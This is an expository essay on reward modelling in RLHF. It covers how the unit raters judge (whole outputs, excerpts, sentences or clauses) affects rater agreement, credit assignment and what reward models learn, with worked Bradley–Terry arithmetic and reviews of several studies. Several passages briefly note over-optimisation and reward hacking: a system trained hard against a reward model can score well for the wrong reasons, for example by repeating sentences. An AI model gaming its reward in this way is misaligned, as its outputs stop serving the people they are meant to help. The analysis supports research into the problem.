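# How much text human raters should judge at once: whole outputs, excerpts and sentences in reward modelling

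## What raters are shown and how their labels train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a formula, such as the clarity of an explanation or the usefulness of a summary. Raters, usually paid, compare pairs of outputs and record which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from those records to score any output, and the developers then train the first system to produce outputs that score well. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how the method began with games and simulated robots, then moved on to text summarisation and later to general assistants.

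A rater comparing two one-paragraph answers can read both in full and choose between them. For longer outputs, such as a forty-page report or hours of an agent's recorded work, someone has to decide whether the rater should judge the whole output, an excerpt (a continuous part shown without the rest), a sentence, a single claim, or a marked span of words at a time. This decision can affect how much raters agree, which errors they catch, and what the reward model learns.

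### From a choice between two outputs to a score

A developer shows a rater a prompt, often with the conversation that led up to it, and two responses. The rater picks the better response, and the recorded choice is called a preference label. If both responses are complete outputs, the label is a whole-output comparison. Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point preference scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that does not allow ties, though developers commonly reduce these grades to a winner and a loser before training. Lambert adds that the winning response is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

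The reward model is normally a language model with one small layer added, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Call the numbers for two responses r_A and r_B. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns them into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 0 or 1 as the gap widens. Adding 100 to every score does not change the probability, because only the difference matters. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert regards the formula as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

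Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. For this difference of 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers A. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chooses B. Training pushes on the gap between the scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability of the rater's choice, so the push is 0.27 if the rater chooses A and 0.73 if the rater chooses B. Labels with a low predicted probability therefore change the model most, even when they are rater mistakes.

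Christiano, Leike and colleagues allowed for such mistakes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten, because people slip even when the better option is obvious. Under the plain formula, slips almost never happen when the gap in scores is wide. Raters could also mark a pair as equal, which counted as half a vote for each option, or as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.

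Developers can use the finished reward model in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, in which the system generates N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling the developer goes a step further and fine-tunes the system on the winners. Full reinforcement learning adjusts the system to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

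where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty guards against over-optimisation. The reward model only approximates what raters want, and a system trained hard against it can end up producing text that scores well for the wrong reasons.

As of 2026, developers use this stage alongside many others, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in its overview of training. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model mainly on problems with checkable answers, but the last round used both these problems and general preference reward models.

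### Three choices that people run together

Nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula fixes what A and B are. They can be two essays or two sentences. "Sentence-level feedback" is therefore an ambiguous phrase, and it helps to keep three things apart:

- The **unit of judgement** is the stretch of output that the rater's label applies to.
- The **context shown** is everything the rater can see while judging, including text outside the unit of judgement and any source documents.
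- The **unit of reward** is the stretch of output to which the reward model gives a separate score.

Machine translation offers the clearest example of changing the context raters see while keeping the unit they judge the same. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people rate translated news articles every year. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2019 and 2020 campaigns, in which raters scored each sentence from 0 to 100 and then scored the document. In 2019, raters saw one sentence and its source at a time, in the order of the article, and could not go back or look ahead. In 2020, for most translations out of English, they saw the whole article beside its source and could revise earlier scores.

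A rating method labelled as including document context may not show raters the document. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) distinguishes "segment rating + document context" from "document rating + document context", and the official 2019 WMT rankings were based on the segment version. But according to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), raters in that set-up saw only the current sentence and had to rely on memory for any document context. In the 2020 paper's own set-up, raters saw the neighbouring source sentences on screen and had the full source document in a separate file. This source text can show a rater what a pronoun refers to, but the rater also needs the neighbouring translations to notice that the translation of a name has changed between sentences.

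A reward model can also score a different unit from the one raters judged. The usual reward model produces one score, at the end of the response. An outcome reward model, used for reasoning problems, learns from a single correct-or-incorrect label on the whole answer, but training copies that label to every token (a word or fragment of a word), and the model gives each token its own probability of correctness. A process reward model learns from labels on separate reasoning steps and scores each one. Christiano and colleagues had raters compare short video clips, while the reward function scored every time step within them.

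| Arrangement | Unit of judgement | Context shown | Unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual preference reward model | Whole response | Conversation and both responses | Whole response |
| Outcome reward model | Whole answer | Problem and answer | Each token |
| WMT 2019 sentence scores | Sentence | That sentence and its source | None (evaluation only) |
| WMT 2020 sentence scores | Sentence | Whole article and its source | None (evaluation only) |

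A developer could also use sentence scores from a screen like the 2020 one to train a reward model that scores sentences, or average them to train one that scores whole articles.

The WMT ratings are used to rank translation systems, not to train them, but they are still relevant to reward models. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same basic job, since both measure the quality of generated text and are meant to match human judgement. He also notes that metrics tend to be narrow, while reward models have to cover many tasks and an organisation's own policies. Translation is a fair guide to what raters can see in a text, but a weaker guide to how they weigh its merits when there is no source to check it against.

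### Errors within a sentence and errors between passages

A local error is one that a rater can see within a single sentence, given the source. If a company's accounts show a loss of 4 million and the summary reports a loss of 40 million, the rater needs only that sentence and the accounts to find the error. A rater can see a cross-passage error only by reading separate parts of the output together. Examples include contradictions and names that change halfway through.

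*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a Chinese news article about a festival in Hong Kong. A translation system called the event the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who reads only English and sees only the second sentence may well think Hong Kong holds a python festival. The mismatch is obvious when the two sentences are read together.

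The example doesn't fit the definition cleanly, because a rater who knows Chinese and can see the source can catch "Python" within its own sentence, which makes the mistranslation also a local error. A clearer example would be a translation that used "Ullambana Festival" in one place and "Ghost Festival" in another, since either name is defensible alone and only the switch is wrong. Läubli and colleagues observe that ratings of isolated sentences don't capture faults of cohesion (the links between sentences) or coherence (the sense of the text as a whole). Isolation can also hide some mistranslations, since a rater may not be able to tell what a sentence was supposed to mean.

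### Agreement and accuracy

Rater agreement is how far different raters give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they match, and its weakness is that some matches come from luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They both label the same 20 utterances as statements and the same 50 as requests, so they agree on 70%. One person uses "statement" 30 times and the other uses it 40 times. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6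 = 54% of the utterances on average. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or only about 0.35, even though they agree on 70% of the utterances.

Raw percentage agreement is misleading when most items belong to one category. If 95% of items do, two raters who label at random in that proportion will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is below chance. This affects comparisons between units of judgement. Raters who mark single sentences as sound or faulty may see mostly sound ones, while choices between two documents can split fairly evenly. The sentence task can then show higher agreement even if the raters judge no better.

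Exact matches are rare on a 0–100 scale, so Grundkiewicz and colleagues count two raters as agreeing when their scores fall within a set tolerance of each other. By their formula, two people scoring at random would agree about 29% of the time at a tolerance of 15 points, and a wider tolerance raises that figure.

Accuracy, as distinct from reliability, is the share of a rater's labels that match a reference label, which may come from an expert or from an error that the experimenters planted. Labels must be reliable to be valid, since raters who contradict each other cannot all be right. But reliable labels can still be invalid, because two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong," as Artstein and Poesio put it.

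Raters may also share a blind spot that the task design created. If five English-speaking raters see only the Python sentence, all five may pass it, agreeing perfectly but all wrong. If they see the article, perhaps three will notice the changed name and two will miss it, so agreement falls but accuracy rises. Higher agreement on a shorter unit therefore has at least two possible explanations: the raters are judging better, or they are all missing the same thing. Only a reference label can distinguish between these, and for matters of taste there may be no such label.

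### What changes when outputs are long

The most obvious drawback of having raters compare long outputs is the reading time. At 250 words a minute, a rater can read two 200-word answers in under two minutes, but two 10,000-word reports take 80 minutes. Each comparison gives the developer one preference label.

Memory is a second difficulty. According to Grundkiewicz and colleagues, raters who see sentences one at a time may forget a detail that the current sentence depends on. Keeping a long document on the screen makes that detail available but adds to the raters' mental load, which may make their ratings less reliable as the session goes on.

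Lambert's *Lecture 8* stresses that even for a short answer, one number has to stand for helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and more. For a long output, the number also has to cover many passages of uneven quality. If report A has an excellent opening but an invented citation on page nine, and report B is dull but sound, a rater who prefers A produces a label that favours everything in A, including the invented citation.

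Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output earned or lost the reward. Suppose an output's score is the sum of the scores of its two halves. A total of 2 could come from halves worth 3 and −1, or from halves worth 1 each, and a label on the whole output cannot distinguish these cases. Comparisons among many other outputs may eventually distinguish them, if good openings and invented citations appear separately often enough. A span label addresses the problem directly by marking a particular stretch of text and recording what is good or wrong there. Lambert describes such fine-grained labels as a richer signal that is harder to collect and that developers seldom use on a large scale. Span labels also depend on the context shown, since a rater who sees page nine but cannot look up the citation cannot know that it is invented.

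## Theory and simulation: what is gained and lost by comparing shorter pieces

A rater who compares two 20-sentence outputs reads 40 sentences and records one choice. Comparing them sentence by sentence would produce 20 choices from the same reading. The theoretical case for short units is based on this difference. The case against them is that a text has qualities, such as consistency, that no single sentence has.

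### How much a label can carry

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. A whole-output comparison therefore gives the developer at most 1 bit, and 20 sentence comparisons give at most 20. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) make this argument in *SP3O* for a method that trains agents on comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. They write that when labels are binary, many short comparisons yield more information than fewer long ones of the same total length.

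Twenty bits is only a ceiling, and real labels may carry far less. Suppose one 20-sentence output is better than another by 0.05 in every sentence, perhaps because its style is slightly clearer throughout. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who compares one pair of sentences picks the better one 51% of the time. For a rater who compares the whole outputs, the gap is 1.0, and they pick the better one 73% of the time. The single whole-output label therefore carries about 0.16 bits about which output is better, while the 20 sentence labels together carry about 0.009. Short units do badly here because the difference is spread over the whole text, and they do much better when it is concentrated in one place.

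### A false sentence among nineteen others

In a simple model, a rater compares two outputs of 20 sentences each. One output contains a false sentence, whose quality is 1.0 lower than that of the corresponding sentence in the other. The remaining 19 sentences in each output vary independently in quality, with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.5. The rater always picks the text with the higher total quality.

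Each of the 38 ordinary sentences adds a variance of 0.5² = 0.25 to the difference between the totals. Variances of independent quantities add, so the difference has a variance of 38 × 0.25 = 9.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.08. The sound output is ahead by 1.0 on average, which is only 0.32 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the rater prefers the output with the false sentence about 37% of the time.

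In these cases the rater is right to prefer the output with the false sentence, because it is better overall. But the label counts in favour of the false sentence as well as the 19 others that outweighed it, which creates a credit assignment problem. Asking more raters about the same pair doesn't help, since raters who make no errors would all give the same answer. The developer needs new pairs, in which the same kind of falsehood appears among different sentences. It takes about 40 such pairs, or 1,600 sentences of reading, to have a 95% chance that raters prefer the output without the falsehood in most of them.

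If the rater compares only the false sentence with its counterpart, the gap is 1.0 and no other sentences obscure it, so the errorless rater always picks the true one. This label provides one bit of information about which output contains the falsehood, compared with 0.047 bits for the whole-output label. It also identifies the false sentence for the reward model.

Medium-length excerpts fall in between. In the table below, the rater compares matching excerpts from the two outputs, and the last column refers to the pair that contains the false sentence.

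| Sentences per excerpt | Comparisons from the same reading | Standard deviation due to the other sentences | Chance that the excerpt with the false sentence wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3.08 | 37% |
| 10 | 2 | 2.12 | 32% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.41 | 24% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.71 | 8% |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Halving the length barely helps. Most of the gain arrives only when the excerpts are down to a few sentences.

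The example favours short units in two ways. First, it ignores the mistakes that real raters make about single sentences. A rater who followed the Bradley–Terry formula would pick the true sentence only 73% of the time, compared with about 61% for picking the sound output as a whole. Second, it pairs the sentences of the two outputs, but the sentences of real outputs rarely line up this way. A rater who has the source can avoid the pairing problem by marking the false sentence instead of comparing it with another.

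### Why coarse labels favour short pieces

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) worked out how finely to divide the behaviour of an agent that learns as it acts. They split an episode of H steps into m equal excerpts, which they call segments, and the agent receives one signal for each. The signal is either a thumbs up or down, with the probability of a thumbs up given by a logistic function of the excerpt's total reward, or a noisy report of the total itself. They measure learning by the shortfall, which is how much less reward the agent earns over all its episodes than the best possible behaviour would.

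With thumbs up or down, their upper bound on the shortfall contains the factor

exp(H × r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward that a step can earn. For an episode of 20 steps with rewards of up to 0.5, the factor is about 148 if the rater judges the whole episode, 12 if the rater judges halves, and 1.3 if the rater judges single steps. Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size.

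In this theory, short excerpts help because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. A long episode of decent behaviour adds up to a large total, so the rater gives it a thumbs up almost regardless of any one step, and the label no longer shows which steps were good. The advantage of short excerpts therefore comes from the coarseness of the label. If the rater could accurately report the total as a number, splitting the episode into shorter pieces would hardly help.

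Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, found the same contrast in tasks with too many situations to list, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their bounds for binary labels also contain the square root of m, so finer cutting stops helping once the exponential factor is close to 1. They then let the algorithm choose where to cut, and equal pieces gave the best bound. I would not read this as advice to cut documents by word count, since the theory does not account for a rater who finds a complete paragraph easier to follow than a piece that joins the end of one paragraph to the start of the next.

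Flattening affects preference labels less than thumbs up or down, because preferences depend only on the gap between the two outputs' totals. That gap can be small even when both outputs are long and have high totals. Some flattening remains, though. In the 20-sentence example, a gap of one standard deviation is 3.08, and at that gap the Bradley–Terry formula already gives a 96% probability that the higher-scoring output is preferred.

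### Quality that does not add up

All of these calculations rest on the assumption that the quality of a text is the sum of the qualities of its sentences. A small example shows how that assumption can be wrong.

A traveller asks how to get to Edinburgh and receives two sentences of advice. The first recommends either the train or the plane, and the second gives directions to either the station or the airport. The advice is good if it pairs the train with the station or the plane with the airport, and useless if the two sentences don't match.

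No set of fixed sentence scores can give the good advice the higher total in both cases. Train–station has to outscore train–airport, so the station sentence needs a higher score than the airport sentence. But plane–airport also has to outscore plane–station, which requires the reverse. Collecting more labels on isolated sentences won't help, because all four sentences are faultless on their own.

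A rater who reads the opening sentence first can judge the closing one without difficulty. The quality of any text can be written as a sum of sentence scores if each score is the amount by which that sentence changes the quality of the text so far. The example therefore counts against judging sentences in isolation, but not against judging them one at a time with the earlier text in view. Judging them in context takes more reading time, since a rater must read the first 19 sentences before judging sentence 20.

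Contradictions are only one way for the sum to go wrong:

- **Omissions.** A leaflet about a medicine can be true in every sentence and still leave out a fatal interaction with another drug. There is no sentence for the rater to mark.
- **Repetition.** A true and useful sentence earns its score again each time it appears, although the second copy is worth nothing to the reader.
- **Structure.** Shuffling the sentences of a report leaves the sum of their isolated scores unchanged.

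Averaging the scores removes the reward for repetition, but the best output is then a single excellent sentence. These faults may hardly show up in the outputs that raters first label, since few writers repeat a sentence 20 times. However, training a system to maximise the sum can push it towards such repetition.

### What raters judge when they see an excerpt

The arithmetic so far also assumes that raters judge an excerpt only by what happens inside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) questioned this for recorded behaviour. It calls the usual assumption the partial-return model, in which the rater adds up the rewards earned within each excerpt and the difference between the two sums goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues assumed this model for their video clips.

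Knox and colleagues proposed a regret model instead, in which the rater judges how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret = best value from the start − (reward in the excerpt + best value from the end)

where "best value" is the total reward that perfect decisions would collect from that point on. The lower an excerpt's regret, the more likely the rater is to prefer it.

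In a game that deducts one point per step, two delivery vans each start six steps from their destination. One drives two steps towards it and the other drives two steps away. Each loses two points, so under the partial-return model raters are equally likely to prefer either van. The van that gets closer has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and the other has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Under the regret model, raters prefer the van that gets closer 98% of the time.

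To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught a delivery game to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 50 of whom gave 1,812 preferences between three-move excerpts. The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. A more flexible formula fitted better still, at 0.55. It gave the situation at the end of an excerpt almost as much weight (0.94) as the rewards inside it (1.0), and the situation at the start about half as much. The result comes from one simple game whose scoring rules the researchers had taught the players, but it suggests that people judging an excerpt also consider where the behaviour is heading.

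The two models give identical probabilities when actions have predictable results and both excerpts start from the same situation and run to the end of the task. The starting values then cancel out, and no reward remains to be earned at the end. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, so developers have to choose between the models only if they show raters excerpts instead of whole outputs.

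In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) had simulated raters compare whole episodes rather than excerpts, even in insulin-dosing simulations that run for 5,760 steps. Calculating regret took too much computation in their tasks. Labelling excerpts by partial return would have been easy but, given the earlier results, would not have resembled human judgement. Comparing whole episodes made credit assignment harder, which they suspect caused the noise in their results.

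Knox and colleagues also found that comparing excerpts of equal length doesn't determine the value of length itself. Under the partial-return model, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both sums equally and changes no preference, but it can completely change the best behaviour. For example, if the reward for each step changes from −1 to +1, an agent that should have finished quickly should now never finish. When the researchers removed the pairs with early-ending excerpts from their human data, the reward function they learned with the partial-return model led to a score of −12.7, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. The regret model still led to 0.999.

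The same gap could occur with text. If raters only compare single sentences, a developer can use their labels to rank sentences but not to tell whether an extra sentence improves an output or pads it. A developer who adds up sentence scores would have to determine that another way, for example by including comparisons between outputs of different lengths.

### Longer excerpts with a fixed number of labels

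In further simulations, Knox and colleagues varied the length of the excerpts, using 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 or 20 random moves in small, randomly generated delivery tasks (30 according to the text, 100 according to the figure captions). Simulated raters labelled between 3 and 3,000 pairs, following either the partial-return or the regret model, with or without random error. The researchers then learned a reward function under the same model that had produced the labels, and counted how often the best behaviour under the learned reward was also close to the best under the true one.

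| Model behind the labels | Random error in the labels | Mean rank correlation between length and success | Effect, in the researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | No | 0.80 | Large improvement |
| Partial return | Yes | 0.51 | Some improvement |
| Regret | No | 0.25 (not significant) | None |
| Regret | Yes | 0.47 | Minor improvement |

Excerpt length probably matters less under the regret model because each label already reflects what follows the excerpt. Even a single move shows whether the agent has made its prospects worse.

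Longer excerpts did better in most conditions, but this may not contradict the information argument, because the researchers held the number of labels fixed and let the amount of viewing grow. A thousand comparisons cover 40,000 moves with 20-move excerpts and 2,000 with single moves. The simulations show that a longer comparison can be more useful than a short one, but not that it is 20 times as useful, which it would have to be to justify the extra viewing when a rater's time is limited.

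### The best length for a fixed amount of viewing

Assmus and colleagues held the amount of viewing fixed instead. Their model of the rater lies between partial return and regret. The rater adds up the rewards in the excerpt, then adds a forecast of how things will go if the agent carries on in the same way. For an excerpt of L steps, the score is

discounted reward in the first L − 1 steps + γ^(L−1) × (true value from the last step onwards + forecasting error)

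The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The forecasting error lies between −ν and ν. As before, the difference between the scores of two excerpts goes into the logistic formula. This rater only has to predict the behaviour on the screen, whereas the regret model requires the rater to know the best possible behaviour.

Suppose that raters can view N steps in total. According to Proposition 1 in the paper, the error in the estimated value of the agent's behaviour is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

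(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The square-root term is sampling error, which grows with excerpt length because the same N steps yield fewer excerpts to average. The ν term comes from the raters' forecasts, and it shrinks as excerpts get longer because discounting gives less weight to what happens after the excerpt ends.

An example shows how these two parts trade off. Let γ be 0.99, δ 0.05 and N one million steps, and let raters' forecasts be wrong by up to 10 points when the highest possible value is 100. The bound is 10.2 for single steps, 5.6 for excerpts of 100 steps, 3.8 for 300 steps and 6.1 for 1,000 steps. It is lowest for excerpts of about 290 steps, or about 135 steps if raters can view only 100,000 steps in total.

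However, the best length is sometimes a single step. The bound is lowest for single steps if raters forecast perfectly, which makes ν zero, or if the budget is small enough (10,000 steps in this example). The argument for longer excerpts here depends entirely on raters forecasting poorly. The analysis leaves out the coarseness of binary labels, because the proof averages the raters' scores as if they had reported them as numbers. It therefore cannot confirm the claim that many short comparisons carry more information.

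To test the predicted trade-off, Assmus and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, in episodes of 1,000 steps. They tried excerpts of 5 to 40 steps with six viewing budgets, from one-sixteenth to twice the budget in their main experiment, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. The best excerpt length rose with the budget, as the bound predicts.

The simulated raters had two advantages over people. Each pair received 50 votes, so the training signal was closer to a measurement of the gap between the two excerpts than to a single choice. The forecast was also based on the rewards that the agent actually went on to earn in that episode. A person watching a five-step clip doesn't know those rewards, and the bound implies that worse forecasts make longer excerpts preferable. The experiment supports the pattern, but the particular lengths should not guide work with human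 raters.

The same paper includes a small test on text. The researchers trained GPT-J, a language model from 2021, to write less toxic continuations of prompts that tend to provoke toxic ones. An automatic toxicity detector replaced the rater. Two existing training methods, Online DPO and P3O, used comparisons of whole continuations of up to 64 tokens. For SP3O, the researchers split the continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random, which kept the amount of text to compare about the same.

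Sentence comparisons gave better results than Online DPO and about the same as P3O. Lengthening the continuations to 128 and 256 tokens made toxicity fall faster with sentence comparisons and more slowly with whole continuations. The trade-off between low toxicity and staying close to the original model barely changed, so the benefit was mainly speed.

Toxicity is close to an ideal case for short units. A reader can usually recognise an insult without the sentences around it, and can say which of two sentences is nastier even if they come from texts on different topics. Judging whether the fourth sentence of one legal summary is better than the ninth sentence of another would be much harder. The detector also didn't have the trouble with long texts that a human rater might have, so the gain came only from more labels and more precise placement.

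### From agents to text

Some of the assumptions in this work suit text well. The formulas require actions to have predictable results, which is true of writing because adding a sentence to a draft produces the draft plus that sentence. Two responses to the same prompt also start from the same point. Results are no longer predictable when a system holds a conversation or uses tools, because the user's reply or the tool's result may depend on chance.

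It is less clear what counts as a step in text. Knox and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning of language models as learning from excerpts of length 1, because they treat the whole response as a single action. If a step is a token instead, the same response is hundreds of steps long. The excerpt lengths of 1 to 20 steps in their simulations therefore don't correspond to any particular number of sentences.

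Excerpts of text also leave out more context than excerpts of behaviour. A few frames of video show where a robot is and how it is moving, which is most of what a rater needs to predict what it will do next. To predict how a document will continue, a rater needs everything written so far. A rater who sees only page nine has to guess what came before as well as what comes after, and none of the models of the rater accounts for this.

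Discounting doesn't suit most documents, because an invented citation is as serious on page nine as on page one. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bound in Proposition 1 is useless, because its sampling error term is infinite and its forecast error term no longer shrinks as excerpts get longer. A weaker version of the argument still holds, since raters have less to guess when an excerpt covers more of the document, and nothing to guess when they see all of it.

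In the agent simulations, quality is additive because the researchers defined the reward step by step. In text, it is additive only if each score takes the earlier text into account, which doesn't happen when sentences are labelled in isolation.

The simulated raters also never get tired or lose their place. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.0 is as easy to detect between two forty-page reports as between two sentences. Only experiments with people can establish how inaccurate this assumption is.

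## Rater experiments on agreement: whole summaries against single clauses

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had people judge the same long summaries both as wholes and clause by clause, and compared how much the raters' scores differed. They also surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that used datasets whose summaries average at least 150 words, and found that only 44 had people judge long summaries. Raters judged the whole summary in 37 of these papers and smaller units in six. Twelve papers reported rater agreement, and none explained its choice of unit.

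### Two ways of judging 120 summaries

The raters judged faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports what the summary says. The 120 summaries came from two datasets, SQuALITY, with summaries of science-fiction stories in about 227 words, and PubMed, with summaries of biomedical articles in about 205. People wrote some of the summaries, and language models of the time, such as BART and LongT5, generated the rest.

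Three raters judged each summary under each procedure. For the whole-summary ratings, they gave a single score, from 1 to 100 for SQuALITY and from 0 to 5 for PubMed. For the clause ratings, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation into units that were often clauses. Raters saw the source and the summary with one clause highlighted, and marked whether the source supported that clause, yes or no. A summary's score was the percentage of its clauses that the rater marked as supported. The researchers had already set the boundaries, so raters didn't have to agree on where an error began and ended, as they would when labeling spans.

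Krishna and colleagues measured agreement by converting scores to a 100-point scale, taking the standard deviation of the three raters' scores for each summary, and averaging these over all summaries. A smaller standard deviation means closer agreement.

| Summaries | Spread of whole-summary ratings | Spread of clause-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with models blocked from copying six-word sequences | 11.7 | 9.3 |

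Both procedures ranked the systems in the same order. On SQuALITY, human writers came first, then BART-DPR, then BART. On the PubMed summaries with copying blocked, human writers came first, then LongT5, then BigBird. This is mild evidence that the procedures measure the same thing, since two random rankings of three systems match one time in six.

### How much of the gain comes from averaging

A clause-based score is an average of many answers, and averages vary less than single answers even when the raters disagree about everything. If a rater passes each of n clauses independently with probability p, the standard deviation of the score is

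100 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If raters passed each of 20 clauses at random with an 80% chance, their scores would have a standard deviation of 8.9 points. These scores would lie closer together than the whole-summary ratings in the study, even though the raters would have no idea which clauses were faithful.

Krishna and colleagues do not report the number of clauses per summary, but they equate a 24-word summary with roughly two or three clauses. This implies about 19 to 28 clauses for an average SQuALITY summary and 17 to 26 for a PubMed one. The table below uses these ranges.

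| Raters' behaviour | Expected spread, SQuALITY | Expected spread, PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| They toss a coin for each clause | 9.4–11.5 | 9.8–12.1 |
| They pass 80% of clauses at random | 7.6–9.2 | 7.8–9.7 |
| They disagree as often as the real raters did, independently on each clause | 4.6–5.6 | 5.8–7.1 |

By this measure, people tossing coins would agree more closely than the raters who gave each SQuALITY summary a single score, and about as closely as those who did so for PubMed. The spread alone therefore cannot show that clauses are easier to judge.

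The last row of the table comes from an appendix to *LongEval*, which reports agreement on single clauses. All three raters gave the same answer on 82% of SQuALITY clauses and 74% of PubMed clauses. If each rater had passed 80% of the clauses at random, all three would have agreed on 52%. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.74 for SQuALITY and 0.53 for PubMed. So the raters agreed well beyond chance, though less so on PubMed's biomedical articles.

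When three raters split two to one on a clause, their answers, counted as 0 or 1, have a variance of 1/3, and when they are unanimous the variance is zero. Raters split on 18% of SQuALITY clauses, so the average variance is 0.18 / 3 = 0.06 per clause. If disagreements on different clauses were unrelated, raters' scores for a whole summary would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, but the reported figure is 6.8. The true figure is probably higher still, because a standard deviation calculated from only three raters tends to be 11% to 28% too low, depending on the formula. Some disagreements must therefore have run in the same direction across a summary, perhaps because one rater was stricter than the others.

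Better evidence suggests that the clause procedure does produce steadier scores for summaries. Krishna and colleagues correlated both kinds of score with automatic metrics, then repeatedly resampled the raters to see how much the correlations changed. On PubMed, the uncertainty in the correlation averaged 0.15 with clause-based scores and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Compressing scores into a narrower range doesn't change a correlation, so compression alone can't explain this result.

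A single clause judgement is not necessarily more dependable than a single judgement of a whole summary. Averaging whole-summary ratings from several raters would also reduce the noise. If the raters' errors are independent, about three raters would reduce the PubMed spread from 11.8 to 7.3, and seven or eight would reduce the SQuALITY spread from 18.5 to 6.8. Training a reward model on separate clause labels also loses the benefit of averaging within each summary, so clause-level agreement is more relevant in that case than the spread of summary scores.

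### What else differed between the two procedures

The whole-summary ratings for SQuALITY came from an earlier study by the dataset's creators, using raters who had also helped create the dataset. Krishna and colleagues hired new raters for the clauses and accepted only those who scored at least 85% on a test with planted errors. The clause raters also saw highlighted source sentences. The widest gap in the study, 18.5 against 6.8, could therefore be partly due to differences in the raters, screening, rating scale or highlighting, as well as the unit of judgement.

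The PubMed comparison is cleaner because the same researchers collected both sets of labels, but they used different raters for the two tasks so that judging clauses would not influence the whole-summary ratings. All three clause raters had experience with biomedical articles, and two of the three whole-summary raters had doctorates in biomedical fields.

The coarse scale also widened the PubMed spread. On a scale from 0 to 5, one step is worth 20 points out of 100. If two raters give a summary a 4 and the third gives it a 5, the standard deviation is between 9 and 12 points. An average spread of 11.8 is therefore roughly what you get when one rater in three differs from the others by a single step, which most people would not call serious disagreement.

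### Judging half the clauses

Judging every clause is laborious, so Krishna and colleagues tested whether raters could judge a random sample instead. From the full set of labels, they kept each rater's labels for a fraction of the clauses and compared the resulting scores with those based on all the clauses. With half the clauses, Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores was between 0.78 and 0.89. Tau is the share of pairs of summaries that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.89 means that about 94% of pairs kept their order.

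Because the half sample is part of the full set, scores from the two would have a correlation of about 0.71 even if every label were random noise. That corresponds to a tau of 0.5, which is the baseline to use here instead of zero. The result still shows that half the clauses preserve most of the ranking, but part of the agreement comes from the labels that both scores share.

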